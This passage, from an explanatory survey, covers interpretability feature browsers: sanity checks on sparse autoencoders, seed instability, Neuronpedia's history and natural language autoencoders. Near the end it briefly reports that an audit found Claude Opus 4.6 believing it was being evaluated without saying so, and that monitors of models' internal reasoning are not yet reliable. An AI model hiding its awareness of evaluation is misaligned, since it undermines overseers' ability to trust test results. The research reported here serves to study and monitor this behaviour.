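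Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give a stronger reason for caution in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ordinary autoencoders on open models, including Gemma 2 2B, along with three versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. One version kept its random feature directions throughout training, another let each direction move only slightly, and the third fixed the encoder weights that determine what text activates each feature. The restricted versions scored 0.73 on a test of precise edits to the model's behaviour, against 0.72 for the ordinary ones, and 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90.

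An autoencoder can still learn a good deal under these restrictions. Even with random directions, it can learn when to use each one, and the version that permitted slight movement let directions turn by up to about 37 degrees. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary features are random, only that a sensible description and a successful edit are weaker evidence than they seem, since an autoencoder can achieve both without finding directions that the model itself uses as units.

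Activation is a poor guide to whether a feature matters to a particular prediction, as its weak correlation with ablation effects showed. Attribution is a much better guide because it multiplies the activation by the prediction's sensitivity to the feature. For example, a hypothetical feature with an activation of 10 and a sensitivity of 0.01 has an attribution of 0.1, while one with an activation of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.5 has an attribution of 1. A feature page shows the activations as shading but cannot show the sensitivities, which change with the prompt.

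On the prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. When the researchers asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered most, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected if the model did not need to work out a state.

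### "The browser shows what the model knows"

Failing to find a feature for a concept in the browser is poor evidence that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They looked for a concept by running a prompt that mentioned it and taking the five features most active on the final token. Sonnet then described each feature, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

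Many concepts are missing from a dictionary because they are rare. The team searched for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. The 34M dictionary had about 12 million working features, and the rest were dead. By the same rule, a dictionary would need around a billion working features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

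Korznikov and colleagues found a similar bias towards common features in artificial data. They built vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 features to learn. Three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the right features. Anthropic used a different design from these four.

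The lack of a feature for a concept doesn't necessarily mean the information is missing. Even without a feature for New York City, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify it.

### Features from models that have learned nothing

A feature can make sense without reflecting anything the model has learned. Language has patterns of its own, and an autoencoder might find them in the activations of any network that processes text. Bricken and colleagues test for this with a control model whose weights are shuffled, which destroys the structure that training produced.

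The real model's features did better in human scoring, but the shuffled model's features had the higher median in automated scoring of activations, because many of them responded to only a single token and were trivial to describe. Among features that responded to more than one token, the real model's scored higher. The two models also differed in the tokens their features promoted. Claude's predictions about these tokens were right only 50% of the time for the shuffled model, which is no better than guessing.

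In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues extended the comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on versions with random weights, then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then judged whether the tokens highlighted in sample texts matched it. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, and the gap was narrower in larger models. In a control where each token's input was fresh random noise, scores fell to nearly chance.

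As in Anthropic's test, the features themselves differed. In later layers, those from trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those from random models mostly responded to one or a few. Some of the trained models' features covered many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't prove that autoencoders have learned anything from training. On a feature page, examples that share an idea but not a word are better evidence of learning than twenty highlights on the same word.

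### Features that depend on the random seed

An autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different start can lead to a different dictionary. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed that sets those numbers. They matched features across the two autoencoders and counted a match as shared if the encoder weights and the directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42% of features were shared in Pythia 160M and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries had about 131,000 features.

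Some features without a match were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, but the closest feature in the other dictionary was unrelated. A visitor to a browser built from that other dictionary would not have found it.

These percentages may not carry over to Anthropic's dictionaries. They come from autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active. Anthropic used a type that penalizes total activation, which was more stable across seeds. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and Anthropic's are far larger. The 2023 comparison between twin models is encouraging, but it examined only a handful of easy cases, such as the Arabic script feature.

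The critique of the 2024 paper includes a rough check on Sonnet itself. The critic could match only 7 of 22 safety-related features that the paper lists from the 1M dictionary to features listed from the 34M dictionary. But the paper's list was not meant to be complete, and one commenter gave 80% odds that a search of the full map would turn up at least some of the missing features.

The most detailed study so far is more reassuring about the features that matter most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and looked for each feature in all the other runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, though most features turned up in either nearly every run or almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the models and dictionary sizes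 differ and this study matched features by direction alone.

The researchers then removed features from the reconstructed activations and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable features harmed its predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable features fire less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

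Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise, but each run divided that region differently. The page for one of these features may therefore describe an arbitrary part of the region. Neither of Anthropic's browsers marks which features would reappear with a different random seed, and a reader can't tell from the examples.

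## How other researchers copied the design, and how Neuronpedia differs

Other researchers rebuilt the 2023 pages for models that anyone can download. They later added a way for visitors to type in a sentence and see whether a feature fires on it, which neither of Anthropic's browsers allows. Much of their work is now on Neuronpedia, a community website that hosts features from dozens of models and receives some of its funding from Anthropic.

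### Earlier neuron browsers

Public pages for each part of a network existed before Anthropic's browsers. In 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a website with images of what activates the neurons in several vision models. Neel Nanda later built Neuroscope, which shows the text that most strongly activates each neuron in a range of language models.

Neuronpedia is a few months older than Anthropic's first browser. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Lin (2025) writes in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site used data and code from OpenAI and data from Neuroscope.

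### From Anthropic's pages to open copies

Soon after the 2023 paper came out, Nanda released two dictionaries that other researchers could download, along with the training code and a tutorial on loading the dictionaries and interpreting a feature. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), he describes training a dictionary of 16,384 features on an open one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, which took about 12 hours on a single graphics card. Six of the first eight ordinary features he looked at seemed interpretable. One fires on phrases such as "and I" and promotes the ending "'ll".

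About 60% of his features, though, were each active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and Nanda couldn't interpret them. Their encoder weights nearly all pointed the same way, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Anyone opening features from this dictionary at random would mostly have found pages that made no sense. A commenter suggested that these features were dying, but more and more slowly as they fired less often, because a feature's weights change only when it fires. Nanda found this fairly persuasive.

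Callum McDougall then copied the pages themselves with sae_vis, code that "was designed to replicate Anthropic's sparse autoencoder visualisations" (McDougall 2024, *SAE Visualizer*). It produces a page for a single feature, or takes a prompt and ranks the features that score highest on it. Anthropic's 2023 browser has a similar view of the features active in a text, but only for 25 fixed samples. In a later version of sae_vis, hovering over a token also shows how much removing (ablating) the feature changes the probability of the correct token.

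McDougall no longer actively maintains sae_vis and points users to SAELens, a larger library that uses a modified copy of it. Decode Research, the organisation behind SAELens and Neuronpedia, also adapted sae_vis to produce pages in bulk. *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024) again names Anthropic's visualisations as the original model, and the software can output data in the format Neuronpedia needs.

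Lin also credited Anthropic's design. In early 2024 Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, released dictionaries for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small. Lin generated data for more than 3,000 features in each of the model's 12 layers, put them on Neuronpedia, and told Bloom in a comment that the site now had the "Anthropic dashboard" for his features. When Neuronpedia announced its new focus on sparse autoencoders that year, it had no guide to reading these pages and referred users to Anthropic's documentation.

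Some practices from the 2023 release are also common now, though Anthropic's influence on them is harder to judge. One is citing a feature by a number that readers can look up. For example, Lin's comment to Bloom cites a Star Wars feature as 5-RES-JB:1681, where 5 is the layer and RES-JB stands for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom".

Another is to show examples from the whole activation range. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) notes that Neuronpedia supplies text samples at different activation thresholds. Weightpedia, a 2026 project by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, extends the idea to a model's individual weights. It measures how much removing a weight changes the model's predictions and shows examples from different quantile bands of that effect. Each band holds a set share of the examples, which avoids the distortion that comes with Anthropic's equal-width intervals.

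Researchers also increasingly expect a new dictionary to come with pages. When Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski released transcoders for GPT-2 Small, Lin put about 22,000 pages for one layer online without being asked. The pages can take longer to finish than the dictionary. In January 2026, Google DeepMind had finished the weights for Gemma Scope 2, a large set of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, but Neuronpedia was still uploading pages and descriptions (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*).

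### How Neuronpedia grew

Neuronpedia began as a game in which players wrote explanations of what activated a neuron, and a language model scored them. Each score cost about $0.24, which Lin paid personally, so at first players could submit only three explanations a day. They eventually wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

The players also encountered polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings. When one player asked how to describe such a neuron, Lin suggested covering all its meanings in one explanation, such as "the letter c in a word or names of towns near Berlin". Dictionary features are meant to make such explanations unnecessary.

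In early 2024 Lin closed the game and turned the site into a tool for sparse-autoencoder research, with Bloom's guidance. A year's funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks from advanced technology, let Lin work on it full-time. In March 2024 the site added an API, which lets other programs request its data and use its functions. Lin open-sourced the site's code on March 31, 2025, and released more than four terabytes of data covering 11 models.

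By 2026 Neuronpedia listed 40 models and more than five terabytes of data. Its supporters include Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Gemma Scope 2 alone accounts for more than 64 million features across ten models, including transcoder features. The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries together have about 39 million features, most of them dead.

### A GPT-2 Small feature page

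One of Neuronpedia's pages describes feature 23673 in a dictionary called 8-RES_FS24576-JB. Like Anthropic's A/1/3450, this name shows where the feature comes from, in this case a 24,576-feature dictionary that Bloom trained on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The page begins with a description by GPT-4o-mini, "the letter 'A' in various contexts".

The panel of promoted tokens is the counterpart of Anthropic's logit weights, and for this feature it is more informative than the description. The strongest tokens are "cknowled" (1.61) and "cknow" (1.54), and the top ten also include "chieve", "verages", "lot" and "UTH". With an "A" in front, these become the beginnings of "Acknowledge" and "AUTHOR", or complete "Achieve", "Averages" and "A lot". The feature therefore seems to help the model continue after a capital A. The suppressed tokens, which include "Everton" and "Exxon",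 have weaker weights and no obvious pattern, so they may be interference. The weights leave out whatever the model's remaining layers do with the feature, a limitation that didn't apply to Anthropic's one-layer model.

GPT-4o-mini probably missed the pattern because the labelling method used here gives it the text that activates a feature but not the tokens the feature promotes. Neuronpedia has since built *np_max-act-logits*, which it describes as an attempt to replicate one of Anthropic's methods. This method also supplies the top ten promoted tokens. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, Lin (2025) gives the example of a feature that the old method described as a mix of locations, political words and code, and the new one labelled "cities". With the new method, the labelling model also receives the tokens that immediately follow the strongest activations, so it can recognise features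 that predict a particular next token. It labelled one such feature "say 8", which the old method had labelled "citation numbers". Lin warns that the new method may miss subtler patterns in longer passages.

Two more panels list the "neurons" most similar to the feature, as Anthropic did for its small model. But this dictionary decomposes the residual stream, which has no neurons, so the entries are the stream's individual dimensions. The closest, dimension 36, accounts for only 1.3% of the total weight in the feature's direction. Another panel lists the features with the most similar directions, which serves the same purpose as Anthropic's map, but for one feature at a time. The page has no ablation panel.

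According to the page, Neuronpedia made it from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, or about 3.1 million tokens in all. The feature is active on 0.154% of tokens, which would give about 4,800 activations in a sample of that size. A rarer feature, active on one token in a million, would have about three examples, compared with a hundred in Anthropic's 2023 sample.

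### Stored results and live models

| | Anthropic's browsers | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Two one-layer research models (2023); Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 40 open-weight models listed in 2026 |
| Who can add features | Anthropic | Researchers who submit a dictionary; anyone on their own copy of the site |
| Live tests on new text | No | Yes |
| Steering | Results in the 2024 paper | Live, with adjustable strength |
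| Search | Searchable list (2023); feature numbers and maps (2024) | By description, or by which features fire on the user's text |
| Descriptions | By Claude and Anthropic's researchers | By several language models and by users |
| Data access | Web pages | Web pages, API and bulk downloads |
| Recorded settings | In the papers, with Sonnet's size withheld | On the feature page |

The main difference is that Neuronpedia can run its models to test a feature on new text, while Anthropic's browser for Claude 3 Sonnet shows results calculated in advance. For a live test, a server has to run the model as far as the right layer and pass the activations through the dictionary's encoder. Neuronpedia can do this because companies such as Google and Alibaba publish the weights of the models it hosts. Only Anthropic has Sonnet's weights, so nobody else could add live tests. Anthropic could have offered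 them on its own servers without releasing the weights, much as it let customers chat with Sonnet.

Live tests let readers look for text that a feature misses, which recorded activations can't reveal. A reader who doubts the description of the "A" feature can type in "Acknowledge", "apple" and "a lot" and compare the results. Neuronpedia's announcement demonstrates live testing with a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine and a feature that seems to be about Star Wars. A few sentences can show that a description is wrong, but not how often it fails.

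Searching by text has a similar advantage. It finds features by their activations, so it can find a feature that a language model described badly, which a search of descriptions would miss.

But running models for visitors, which Anthropic's stored pages don't require, is expensive and sometimes unreliable. One night in Neuronpedia's early days, a burst of simultaneous searches triggered a bug and took down the server. According to *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026), the site now runs on software that processes text more than 40 times as fast as a standard library on one large model.

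The Sonnet browser's main advantage is that in 2024 it gave outsiders a look inside a commercial model they could not have studied themselves. Neuronpedia's pages let readers experiment only on open models, though some of those are now probably more capable than Sonnet was.

### Feature pages inside other tools

Since 2025, many people have reached feature pages through attribution graphs instead of lists. An attribution graph shows how the features active on a prompt influence one another and the model's next token. Neuronpedia added a tool for making them in late May 2025, in its first collaboration with Anthropic. Users enter a prompt, wait a few seconds and click on any feature in the graph to see its details. By June 13, they had made almost 5,000 graphs. The tool could then generate new graphs only for Gemma 2 2B, but the site also displayed stored graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku from one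 of Anthropic's papers.

Neuronpedia has adapted its pages to new kinds of components. In April 2026 it added pages that show positive and negative activations side by side, for an OpenAI model in which both carry meaning. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that activates most positively on the Python keyword "for" and most negatively on the function "sorted". A page that showed only positive activations would leave out the neuron's response to "sorted".

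ConceptViz lets users start with a concept instead of a feature. Li and colleagues argue that existing dashboards leave researchers to inspect huge numbers of text snippets without a clear way to connect them to the model's behaviour. They built their tool on Neuronpedia's data for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers with a 16,384-feature dictionary for each, or about 426,000 features. When a user enters a concept, the tool suggests which layers' dictionaries match it best. The user can then explore related features on a map, test them on new text and steer the model with them. The tool also helps users refine ambiguous queries such as "interest", which could mean a hobby or a bank charge.

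### From feature pages to written descriptions

In 2026 Anthropic began translating activations directly into text. The motive, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that tools such as sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves", so someone still has to interpret their output. The new method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), uses two models that start as copies of the one under study. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The method is still an autoencoder, but it represents the activation as text instead of a list of active features.

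Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The descriptions are easier to read than a set of feature pages but harder to check, because a feature page lets readers compare a description with the text that activated the feature. Training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being faithful, and they can include things that aren't there.

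Neuronpedia hosts versions of the tool for two open models. When its team gave the tool the directions of sparse-autoencoder features, it sometimes produced reasonable descriptions. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, stress that the experiment was unscientific and that they don't know why the method works. If the method proves reliable, it could be a cheaper way to label feature pages than using a frontier model.

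On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey writes that the team had long focused on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components, the programme that produced the feature browsers. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text looks more tractable. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring their internal activity more urgent. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

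Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains. McDougall also co-wrote it, so two of the people who did most to spread Anthropic's 2023 work have shifted their focus too.

Researchers are still working on dictionaries. In June 2026 Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented a new kind of sparse autoencoder developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Neuronpedia has kept adding dictionaries for recent models. Anthropic's researchers now also publish interactive work on Neuronpedia. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, link to a demonstration on the site of the J++ lens, an October 2026 method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

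Some researchers are returning to neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has triggers that look unrelated, but it promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also argue that neurons can be described concisely. Their company, Goodfire, published the study with an online atlas where readers can explore the neurons.
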